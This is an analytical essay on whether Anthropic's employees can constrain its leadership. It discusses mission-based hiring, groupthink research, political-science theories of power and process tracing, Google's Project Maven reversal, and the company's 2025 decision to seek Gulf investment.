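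Her reputation does not persuade everyone. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Clark in October 2025 of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti, who thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say, reports that the White House treated their talk of danger as a commercial tactic. Most customers presumably buy Claude because it works. The staff's reputation probably matters most to people who already worry about AI, and Anthropic recruits many of its researchers from that group.

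Employees can also withdraw the credibility they give Anthropic. Fortune describes people at AI companies asking their former colleagues whether they want to keep working on such a dangerous technology. If Anthropic depends on appearing to have the trust of experts who are frightened of AI, a respected engineer's public resignation could hurt it more than losing her work would. That gives her some leverage, provided she is willing to damage Anthropic.

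## Hiring people who believe in the mission

A resignation over safety can hurt Anthropic only if it employs people who would resign for that reason. The company tries to hire people who believe in its mission. That could give it thousands of employees who care whether their leaders act safely, or it could leave very few who would tell those leaders they are wrong.

### How Anthropic screens applicants

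Screening starts with the application form. According to Fortune (2025), applicants were asked to answer "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words, without help from AI. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic says interviewers will ask technical candidates what motivates them, and that it looks for "a genuine interest in the mission" in non-technical candidates.

Candidates also have a culture interview. Daniela Amodei says in Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* that Anthropic has held these interviews "since day one". She recommends that companies write down their values and test for them as objectively as they can, because otherwise interviewers pick people who remind them of themselves.

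Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in interviews, a nominated employee asks candidates about a moral quandary they have faced. One applicant also had to say how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that might cost revenue. A former employee said Anthropic gives interviewers suggested questions rather than a full script. Two former employees said the money question was added later, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, show that candidates were hearing it by 2025.

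The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews to see how candidates actually*, summarising Bloomberg Businessweek's reporting, says that failing the culture interview more or less ends an application. One candidate wrote on Blind that he had admitted he would not be happy with worthless stock, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online* repeats an online post in which a candidate linked their rejection to their support for open-source AI and said they were asked in the feedback to "reflect" and perhaps get back in touch. Both candidates' accounts are unverified and one-sided.

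The question about worthless stock tests whether a candidate puts safety ahead of money. But in that scenario leadership has already chosen safety, so a good answer shows only that the candidate would accept the choice. It would be more revealing to ask what she would do if leadership wanted to release a model she thought was dangerous. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company, so some interviewers may ask something like this.

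Candidates can also rehearse. Some spend an average of $4,600 on coaching from current OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who work anonymously. Salaries run up to $850,000 before equity, so a person who cares mostly about money has a strong incentive to learn how to talk about the mission.

### Fearing AI and wanting Anthropic to build it

Believing in Anthropic's mission means believing both that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that our survival depends on Anthropic building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. The writer Jasmine Sun attributes both beliefs to Dario Amodei in a New York Times piece quoted in The Week. A person can hold the first belief without the second. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Nolan reports, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. They presumably feared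 the technology as much as many Anthropic employees did.

Anthropic asks for both beliefs on its careers page. One of the company's principles is that AI could pose "unprecedented risks to humanity". Another is to "ignite a race to the top on safety", which Anthropic could hardly do without models good enough to compete.

Applicants do much of the selecting themselves. Suppose 400 engineers who are good enough for a job at Anthropic think AI could be catastrophic, but 300 of them don't apply because they think nobody should be building it. If Anthropic hires only from the remaining 100, every engineer it employs will think AI could be catastrophic, and none will think the company should stop. There would be hardly any opposition to the company's plans, though an outsider who counted the worried engineers would expect strong opposition.

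Anthropic's actual screening is less thorough than that. It hires some people who don't much fear AI, like the teammate of Vendrov's who wanted to build cool things, and others change their minds after they arrive. But the example shows why counting worried employees is a poor way to estimate how many would resist leadership.

An engineer who holds both beliefs may want Anthropic at the frontier and still think its next model needs another month of testing. Hiring for the mission should therefore reduce objections to the company's strategy much more than it reduces objections to a particular release or contract. Such an engineer will find it hardest to object when leadership says Anthropic's place at the frontier is at stake, and leadership has some freedom to describe a decision that way.

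### Why believers might be a good check

People who fear AI have a reason to look for dangerous behaviour in a model and to keep asking about it when a deadline is near. At Anthropic they can also appeal to the company's own rules. Anthropic calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and says that none of its employees are bystanders to it. An engineer who thinks a plan betrays the mission can object on those grounds, whereas at a company that promised only profits she would have to argue that the plan was bad for business.

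People at Anthropic did appeal to the mission in the early days, but the clearest example came from a leader and concerned a staff dinner. Vendrov recalls that the company once surprised its staff with a sushi chef and unlimited sushi. The next day a co-founder complained on Slack that this set the wrong tone. "We're not here to get rich and eat caviar," he wrote, adding that he would have preferred rice and beans.

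The screening does not keep out people with severe fears. Joe Carlsmith gave a grim estimate of the odds in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, which he published before he started work at the company. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

Employees who believe in the mission are also harder to lure away with money. When Meta was recruiting in 2025, Amodei said that some of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" and that Meta was trying to buy something that was not for sale, "alignment with the mission". Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* names two employees who did leave for Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, both of whom had already worked there for several years. It also quotes Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks that mission matters more to candidates when the difference in pay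 is not enormous, and that engineers' favourite employer may change depending on which company has the best model. If Anthropic's staff do put the mission above money, their own leaders should also find it hard to keep them quiet with money.

Amodei seems to think that people's reasons for choosing an employer can influence companies. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports that he asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected why they did so. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he said. If he is right about his rivals, the same pressure should work on Anthropic. Five excellent candidates who turned it down because they no longer trusted it on safety might get his attention faster than five complaints from current employees.

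Nolan reports that prominent people in AI safety broke with Anthropic in the months before it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If those researchers refuse to work there, they may embarrass leadership, but they won't be inside the company to object to its next decision, and the safety researchers who still apply will be the ones who trust Anthropic most.

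### A doubter who kept losing the argument

Vendrov's memoir describes how someone with doubts can pass the screening and then leave. It covers October 2022 to May 2023, and he warns that it is "merely the experience of one guy in a junior role". He relied on memory, changed some personal details, and says he has very little idea what Anthropic is like now.

Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team when a co-founder of Anthropic took him aside after his interviews. Vendrov said that governments would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder disagreed, saying that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that they trusted him, the co-founder. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to join. A claim about private conversations had persuaded him, and he could not check it.

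A recruiter then asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. He could not tell whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes.

By November he doubted Anthropic's main approach to alignment, which was to train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. He didn't see how this would keep working as models grew more powerful. But his colleagues were brilliant, and he knew from earlier research that he was too fond of his own grand theories, so he decided to be more open-minded. In December he still felt that the company was not doing what mattered. Since he could not win any of the arguments, he concluded that he should "work harder, develop better arguments, find stronger evidence". When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager suggested working longer hours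 to fit them in alongside his other work.

He resigned in April 2023, after about eight months according to NDTV. None of his equity had vested, and he says he had not thought about it.

Nobody in this account silences or punishes Vendrov. He treated each lost argument as a reason to doubt himself, which is sensible when the people he is arguing with know more, and they may have been right. But a junior employee with a vague worry will nearly always lose to people who have spent years preparing their answers, whether or not the worry is sound. His was not foolish. Three and a half years later, long after Vendrov had taken his objection elsewhere, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

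He also doubted the strategy itself, and the screening should leave people with that doubt the fewest allies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, had even less time to find any. He told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months, which was two months before his stock would have begun to vest. Both men are known because they chose to talk, so it's unclear from their cases how common such departures are. But doubters do sometimes give up a great deal of money to leave early, which gives them little chance to change anything.

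Those who stay may come to trust leadership so much that they stop checking its reasoning. In its published principles, Anthropic asks employees to assume good intentions "even in disagreement". This makes for better arguments between two engineers, but it may lead an engineer to ask her chief executive fewer questions. On the same page, Anthropic credits the mission with letting staff act quickly together without "being pulled in multiple directions by competing goals". An employee who tries to stop a release is pulling in another direction, and her colleagues may well see her as the one letting the mission down.

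### What happens when people who agree talk to each other

In an experiment published in 2007 as *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small, like-minded groups, each from a single city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions anonymously before and after. The discussions made the liberals more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and reduced disagreement within each group.

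The participants were ordinary citizens who spent a few hours on political questions and had no way of finding out whether they were right. Anthropic's researchers are specialists who work together for years, and an experiment can prove them wrong. That should protect them when they argue about how a model behaves, but much less when they argue about whether OpenAI would slow down if Anthropic did, because no experiment will settle that. The Colorado result also suggests that colleagues who share both beliefs may become more frightened of AI and, at the same time, more certain that Anthropic has to build it.

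An older experiment is more encouraging about what a few doubters can do. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described asking students which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with the group about 37% of the time. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, the students went along with the group only about a quarter as often.

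Asch's students could see the right answer and needed only the courage to say it. Anthropic's engineers usually can't be sure who is right, so they may rely more on their colleagues' judgment. Even so, the experiment suggests that one known doubter in a meeting could make it easier for others to speak. Interviews that turn away the last few doubters could therefore do more damage than one would expect from losing so few people.

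### Calling Anthropic a cult

In February 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in Bloomberg Opinion that people close to the company described a "cult-like atmosphere", a stronger criticism than calling it an echo chamber. In a November column, republished by NDTV as *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, she wrote that former employees had told her they found it hard to argue with colleagues against the "house view" on existential risk. She expects the seven founders to stay in ideological lockstep with Amodei and sees an obvious danger of groupthink. Olson wrote both columns, so they are not independent evidence, and she does not say how many former employees she spoke to.

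Their remark is also ambiguous. If the prevailing view at Anthropic is that AI might kill everyone, pressure to agree could make the company more careful. That pressure would be harmful if it also extended to the view that Anthropic is the right company to take the risk.

The best-known version of the charge came from an OpenAI employee who posts on X as Roon. Gazetteer SF's *The Anthropic cult discourse continues* quotes his essay, which calls Anthropic an organisation that "loves and worships Claude" and "is run in significant part by Claude". He argues that Claude even selects new employees, and so fills the company with people prone to worship it. The Gazetteer's writer has also called Anthropic culty, but did not accept Roon's account as a neutral observation. OpenAI was in court against Elon Musk at the time and had a stock market listing in prospect, and its employees stood to gain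 if a competitor looked fanatical.

Roon isn't wrong just because of where he works, but his claim about hiring fits badly with candidates' accounts of a human employee asking about their values. "Cult" is also a poor description in other respects, because staff contradict Amodei on Slack, and people leave for other jobs or to denounce the company in public. The severance agreements that forbade criticism fit the word better, but Anthropic says it has dropped those terms. The critics mostly describe a milder and more ordinary workplace, where people like their colleagues, admire their boss and rarely meet anyone who thinks the whole project is a mistake.

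### Growing from 2,000 to 5,300

Olson put Anthropic's staff at roughly 2,000 in February 2026. By November it was 5,300, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Even if nobody left, more than six in ten employees had been there for nine months or less. Vendrov joined when the company had about forty people, so what he saw is weak evidence about a company more than a hundred times as large.

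Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of AI systems "that put safety and humans at the center". The complaint is mild, but Amodei appears to share it. A source told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. His doubts suggest that the culture interview may not work as well as Anthropic hopes.

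Growth on this scale makes an echo chamber less likely in the company as a whole. Anthropic could not have found 3,300 people in nine months among the few who work on AI risk, so many of the newcomers must have come from ordinary technology jobs, with ordinary opinions. They may find it easier to say that the company's prevailing view is wrong.

Newcomers may also have less reason to object on safety grounds. A salesperson who thinks the talk of extinction is overdone will not ask leadership to delay a release, and if she disagrees with leadership, it may be because she thinks it is too cautious. Many newcomers also own shares that a long delay would make less valuable. Hiring many such people could break up the consensus at Anthropic but leave fewer employees willing to tell leadership to slow down.

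The effect also depends on how senior the new hires are, since Amodei probably listens most to senior colleagues. If Samuel Marks is right that the most senior employees in AI are the most worried, Anthropic's senior staff will still fear AI however many salespeople the company hires. They will also still believe that Anthropic must build it, because people who feared AI but didn't believe this mostly never applied or have already left.

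## How outsiders can tell whether staff changed a decision

A cautious decision at Anthropic could come from staff pressure or from a belief that leaders and staff share, and the announcement will probably read the same either way. A decision that overrides staff is easier to interpret, but people often read too much into it. If leadership signs a contract despite protests from 200 engineers, the engineers failed to stop that contract, but they may have changed an earlier decision.

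Outsiders also see a skewed sample of disputes. Suppose staff object to ten of leadership's plans in a year, and leadership gives way on five. Staff leak four of the disputes they lost but only one of those they won. A journalist who collects every leak will find that staff won one dispute in five, when they really won half. Anthropic's own accounts probably err the other way, because a company would like its cautious decisions to look unanimous. Averaging the leaks and the press releases would not help, since both tend to leave out the plans that leadership dropped before anyone objected.

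Political scientists ran into these problems when they studied city halls and legislatures, and their methods work reasonably well for companies.

### Power as a difference between two probabilities

*The Concept of Power*, a 1957 paper by the political scientist Robert Dahl, defines A's power over B as getting B to act differently than B otherwise would have. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power when he sends traffic left or right at a junction where most of it normally goes straight ahead. Constraint, as defined at the start, applies the same idea to staff and leadership.

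Dahl measured the amount of power by subtracting one probability from another:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does something when A tries to bring it about, and p₂ is the probability when A does not try. In one of his examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on national television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't. The president's power over that vote is the difference, 0.3.

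If objections from Anthropic's staff raised the chance of a cautious decision from 10% to 40%, staff would have real power but would still lose 60% of the time. Even several defeats are therefore poor evidence that they are powerless. If leaders would choose caution 90% of the time without any pressure, staff can raise the chance by at most 10 percentage points. By this measure, Anthropic's engineers could have less power than engineers at a reckless company simply because Anthropic's leaders need less pressure to choose caution.

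Engineers whose leaders already worry about AI are fortunate. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2012) report a view that people who get what they want without trying have luck rather than power. The difference would matter if Anthropic's leaders stopped worrying about AI, or if less worried people replaced them, because staff would then need power to win any of the cautious decisions they were used to.

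Power can also be negative, when a request makes someone less likely to comply. Dahl imagines a father who makes his son go swimming every time he asks him to stay home and mow the lawn. A public petition for caution might likewise make a company less careful if its chief executive did not want to look weak in front of investors.

Power over one kind of decision does not imply power over another. Dahl criticised a study of a Southern city that asked local leaders to name the ten people they would choose to decide on an important project. The researcher concluded that a small group ran the city, but he had not asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, which different people might have controlled. Anthropic's engineers could likewise have a lot of say over a release date and none over who invests in the company.

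Dahl adds that an attempt at influence must precede the response, and that the people involved must have some connection. He gives the example of a company whose president gets instant compliance with every new policy he announces. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had suggested each policy to him beforehand.

Dahl also warns about a kind of senator he calls the chameleon, who guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. Anyone who counted how often the chameleon was on the winning side would rank him among the most powerful people in the Senate, although he has influenced nobody. An adviser at Anthropic who guessed what Dario Amodei was going to decide and then recommended it would have an equally good record. A researcher has to know what people said before the decision to spot a chameleon, and Dahl admits that such records were hard to get even for the Senate.

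### Plans that nobody proposes

Dahl's method works best when someone visibly tries to change a decision. But Carl Friedrich had already argued in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937) that most influence leaves no outward sign, because people adjust their plans to the reactions they expect. He called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

Friedrich's example is Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When someone asked Crowe in private how much public opinion affected foreign policy, he could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, where the public had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had forgotten his colleagues' almost daily discussions of how Parliament and the public would take each move. Because they had allowed for the public's reaction when they made a policy, they seldom had to reverse it.

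Friedrich concluded from this that if researchers can trace even one reversal to a particular group, that group's influence probably extends much further. This is plausible, since leaders who have had to back down once will be wary of provoking the same people again. But a reversal also shows that leaders misjudged or ignored the opposition when they made the original decision, so a company that keeps reversing itself can't be very good at anticipating its staff.

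Friedrich did not think such influence was always good. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to make Britain's position clear because he feared the reaction of the Liberal public, and some people considered his hesitation a major cause of the war. Leaders who fear their staff's reaction could also be pushed into bad decisions.

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used Friedrich's rule against Dahl's own research on New Haven, Connecticut. A citizens' commission there had never vetoed a proposal from the mayor, Richard Lee, so Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose. Similarly, if a committee of Anthropic employees never blocked a plan, outsiders could not tell from that alone whether it had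 power.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, described how a community's values, rules and existing powers can stop a grievance from becoming an issue that someone has to decide. They called this "nondecision-making". School administrators in one small town had serious complaints but kept them to themselves, because they knew rural values prevailed there and the town liked to settle everything by unanimous vote.

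Outsiders would see no dispute at Anthropic if leaders dropped a plan for fear of their engineers' reaction. They would also see none if engineers kept a complaint to themselves because they expected colleagues to think it disloyal to the mission, and leadership got its way without an argument.

Leaders can also misjudge how their staff would react. Bachrach and Baratz mention people who grudgingly do what they think someone else wants and later find out that nobody would have punished them for refusing. If Amodei gave up a deal because he feared resignations that would never have happened, his staff would still have constrained him, but only until he discovered his mistake.

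*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that this approach does not help empirical research, partly because it fails to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. The objection is serious for Anthropic because anyone who wants to believe in staff power can credit staff with every bad plan the company never adopted, and nobody can prove them wrong. An anticipated reaction should count as evidence only when some trace remains of the plan leadership dropped and of why leadership dropped it.

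### Four questions about each decision

Researchers look for such traces by a method called process tracing. They take a single event, work out what evidence each explanation would lead them to expect, and check for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts these tests by how much they prove. An explanation that fails a "hoop" test is ruled out, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a "smoking gun" test confirms an explanation, while failing only weakens it. Much of the available evidence supports only a weaker test than either, which Collier calls a "straw in the wind."

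The claim that staff constrained a decision must pass a hoop test, which is that leaders knew about the objections, or expected them, before they changed their plan. If complaints arrived a week after the change and nobody had foreseen them, staff did not cause it. A smoking gun would be a dated message in which an executive writes that the company is moving a release because its evaluators refuse to approve the model. Executives have good reasons not to write such messages, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against constraint.

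TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British centre for research on higher education, repeats an example about feeling in a pocket for change. Someone who finds no coins can be fairly sure that there are none. Outsiders who find no sign of a quarrel between Anthropic's staff and leadership have much weaker evidence that there was none, because they cannot read the company's Slack channels.

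These tools lead to four questions about any decision that staff may have influenced:

1. What did leadership intend beforehand? An announced date or an early draft is the best guide to what leaders would have done without objections. If neither exists, the answer is partly a guess.
2. Who objected, and when? Twenty people who know how to train the next model may matter more than 500 who don't. If nobody objected, there has to be some evidence that leaders expected them to.
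3. What changed afterwards? The final decision should differ from the original plan in substance. A better explanation of the same plan is not a change.
4. What else could explain the change? Customers, regulators, investors, a bad test result or a shortage of computing power might have forced it, or leaders might have had second thoughts of their own.

These questions are easier to answer when a decision leaves more public evidence. Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, so anyone can compare the old and new versions. Decisions about investors, such as the 2025 decision to seek money from the Gulf, normally leave less on the public record.

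Rival explanations do not always exclude each other, as Collier notes in a 2019 addendum to his article. Leaders who already have doubts about a release may delay it after a small push from staff, when neither the doubts nor the push would have been enough alone. Different leaders may also have different reasons. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a Southern town that obeys a court order to desegregate. Its officials fear punishment for contempt, some moderate residents think the ruling is legitimate, and others follow people they respect. Similarly, one Anthropic director might vote for a delay because she feared resignations and another because the safety tests worried him. Staff would have changed the decision only if the company would have gone ahead without her vote.

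### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider has no idea whether staff constrain leadership at a company or whether leaders and staff share a belief in caution. To keep the arithmetic easy, she treats these as the only two possibilities and gives each a probability of 0.5.

Employees then sign a petition for more testing, and the company delays its new model. She thinks a delay had a probability of 0.6 if staff constrain leadership and 0.4 if they merely share its beliefs. The delay was therefore 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if staff constrain leadership. She multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 1 by 1.5 and gets 1.5 to 1, a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.60. That is only slightly above the 0.50 she started with, even though the petition and the delay looked impressive together.

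She starts again at odds of 1 to 1, but this time the evidence is that leadership publicly announced a decision, staff objected, and leadership reversed it. She gives this a probability of 0.3 if staff constrain leadership and 0.05 if the two share beliefs. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 1 and the probability of constraint rises to 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86.

The reversal is much better evidence of constraint than the delay, even though it was less likely under either explanation. Executives dislike taking back an announcement, so reversals would be rare even at a company where staff had a lot of power. But leaders who had wanted the cautious option from the start would have had little reason to announce the bolder one. By the same figures, if there had been no reversal, the probability of constraint would fall only from 0.50 to about 0.42.

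The result depends on her assumptions. If she thought leaders who agreed with staff had a 0.15 probability of reversing themselves, instead of 0.05, perhaps because they often changed their minds, the reversal would raise her probability of constraint only to 0.67. A sceptic who accepted her other original figures but started at odds of 4 to 1 against constraint would end at 6 to 4 in favour, or a probability of 0.60.

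If the delay and the reversal had nothing to do with each other, such as a late model in March and a cancelled contract in October, she can reasonably combine the two pieces of evidence by multiplying 1.5 by 6, which gives odds of 9 to 1 and a probability of 0.90. But if leadership reversed itself by moving the release date it had announced, the delay and the reversal are the same event. The probability should then stay at 0.86, because she has already counted that event.

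News coverage creates the same problem. If three articles about the delay all rely on one leaked message, a reader who counts them separately will multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and get a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.60. Several decisions can also have a common cause. A frightening incident at a rival might lead a company to postpone a model, tighten a policy and pause a training run within a month. Those decisions would not be three independent signs of staff power.

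### What visible influence looked like at Google

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, led to one of the clearest reversals at a large technology company. Google began working on it in 2017 and expected the work to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year, according to internal emails obtained by The Intercept, so its leaders evidently did not plan to stop.

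In April 2018 The New York Times reported that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". By mid-May the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over the contract. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

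Leaders dropped a plan after staff objected to it. They probably did not already share the staff's view, since executives who had opposed military work from the start would not have expected to expand it. According to Gizmodo, Greene also told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her remark is nearly conclusive evidence of staff influence, though the backlash included bad publicity and criticism from outside academics as well as the employees' letter. The employees had caused much of the publicity, so it is hard to say how much they would have achieved without it.

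The resignations can't have affected the work itself much, because Google's parent company had more than 80,000 employees and could easily replace a dozen. The thousands of signatures and weeks of news coverage probably had more influence. If Anthropic's leaders are similar to Google's, a public protest by employees who stay might worry them more than a few departures.

Google's staff won less than they had asked for. The company finished the existing contract and said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google had conceded a written ban on weapons in its principles, but removed it in February 2025, less than seven years later.

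For a while the dispute also seemed to affect decisions that staff had not yet fought, as Friedrich would have expected. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. But it also said it lacked some of the government certifications it needed, which might have been reason enough to withdraw.

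### Records that would settle the matter

Outsiders know about Google's Project Maven because employees leaked so much. To tell whether staff changed a decision at Anthropic, outsiders would usually need records that only the company has.

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence. Versions of a release plan from the day before and the day after a staff meeting would show what leaders had intended and what they changed, without relying on anyone's memory. Comments on the drafts might show who asked for the change.

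Minutes of board and executive meetings would be the next best evidence, because they can include leaders' reasons. But whoever writes the minutes knows that lawyers may read them one day, and may leave out that the board feared how its engineers would react. Staff could therefore have constrained a decision even if the minutes don't mention it.

Sworn testimony is less reliable than either, although witnesses can be punished for lying and a lawyer can ask them directly about their motives. Executives usually testify long after the event, when they have had time to settle on a flattering version, and people can be honestly mistaken about why they changed their minds. A lawsuit over one of Anthropic's decisions could produce such testimony.

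A single staff survey would be the weakest evidence. An anonymous survey taken before a decision would show how many employees objected, including those who never post on Slack or talk to reporters, but not whether leaders cared. A long series of surveys would be more useful, because a researcher could compare how often leadership chose caution when most employees wanted it and when few did. That comparison would come close to Dahl's measure of power, but it would overstate employees' power if they tended to adopt leadership's view before each survey.

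## The 2025 decision to seek Gulf investment

On 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's employees on Slack that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, two Gulf monarchies with very large state investment funds. He admitted that the money would "enrich dictators". Someone leaked the message to WIRED, giving outsiders a rare look at how he defends an awkward decision to his staff.

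The plan to seek Gulf investment was hard to reconcile with a principle that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had stated. In a 2024 essay, quoted in The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), he wrote that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate" and that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Employees who disliked the plan could have cited his essay in their objections.

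### What Anthropic had refused before

In March 2024 bankers were selling a stake of about 8% in Anthropic that FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, had bought in 2021 for $500 million. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* relays a CNBC report, based on unnamed sources, that several state investment funds were interested and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge potential buyers but were not running the sale.

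The largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares was nevertheless from the Gulf. FTX's estate planned to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers, according to court documents described in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi company, was to pay $500 million for 16.6 million of them. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links ATIC to Mubadala, an investment company with ties to the Abu Dhabi government. If FTX's whole stake still amounted to 8% of Anthropic, ATIC was buying about 3% of the company.

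Journalists have mostly described the 2025 plan as a U-turn. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* called it "a major reversal", and Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an "ethical reversal". Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) goes further and says Anthropic had at first ruled out all money from the region. The 2024 reports support the narrower claim that Anthropic refused Saudi money, while its founders apparently did not stop a buyer linked to Abu Dhabi.

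Anthropic's approach still changed in 2025. The money from the FTX sale went towards repaying the exchange's customers, so Anthropic gained nothing from ATIC and had no reason to please it. Amodei was now proposing to ask Gulf governments for money directly, and perhaps to ask again later.

### Why the money had become harder to refuse

By then Anthropic's competitors had been doing business in the Gulf for more than a year. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* lists the main deals. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, in April 2024. That September Microsoft joined MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, in a data-centre fund that could grow to $100 billion. In January 2025 OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States, with MGX as one of its partners.

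American policy had changed too. Phenomenal World (2026) describes how Donald Trump rescinded the Biden administration's detailed controls on AI chip exports on the day he landed in Riyadh in May 2025. Saudi Arabia secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors. Anthropic had refused Saudi money on national security grounds, but the US government was now encouraging ties with the Gulf that were much closer than a minority shareholding.

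Both developments help to explain why Amodei acted in 2025 rather than a year earlier, and neither has anything to do with his staff.

### Amodei's argument to his staff

Amodei's main argument was financial. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that the Middle East had a "truly giant amount of capital", "easily $100B or more", and that without access to it, it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". For employees who already believed that a careful company has to be at the frontier, this argument was almost enough to justify seeking the investment.

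Amodei's argument for seeking Gulf investment was weaker than it may have sounded. The $100 billion was his estimate of what the region had to invest, and Anthropic could expect only part of it. He also said only that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without Gulf money, so Anthropic might still have done it with money from elsewhere, on more expensive terms or with more delay. To judge whether Gulf money was necessary, an employee would have needed to know how much other investors were offering, and Amodei was much better placed to know that.

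He then addressed several objections himself. The first was that bad people would profit. He called this "a real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it", but thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. He was right in the sense that a company that sells shares to large funds cannot vet everyone who will eventually share in the profits. But the question at issue was whether to ask a particular government for money, and refusing to do that is much easier than vetting every beneficiary.

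Another worry was influence. According to The Intercept, Amodei conceded that the investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. A fund can have this influence without a board seat, because Anthropic's leaders have a reason not to annoy it if they hope it will invest again.

His answer was to accept only passive investment, from shareholders who would have no say in how Anthropic was run. He distinguished this from building large data centres in the region, which he opposed because it would put the hardware behind advanced AI within reach of authoritarian governments.

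The distinction between investment and data centres makes sense. A government that owns a small share of Anthropic gets a share of the profits and perhaps a sympathetic hearing. If it had a huge data centre on its territory, it could threaten to cut off the power, seize the chips or demand computing time for its own projects. It could also spend the profits on chips, but a government as rich as Abu Dhabi's can buy chips without that money. But the limit on data centres depends on Anthropic's leaders continuing to refuse them, and the investors' soft power, which Amodei admitted to, would make refusing harder.

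He also expected people to call Anthropic hypocritical. He dismissed this as a "Comms Headache" and blamed commentators he called "very stupid" and poorly informed. His more serious reply was that the industry was in a "race to the bottom" because companies gained an advantage by dealing with the Gulf. He argued that Anthropic would rather none of them did so, but would lose out if it alone held back. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, in a passage quoted by The American Bazaar.

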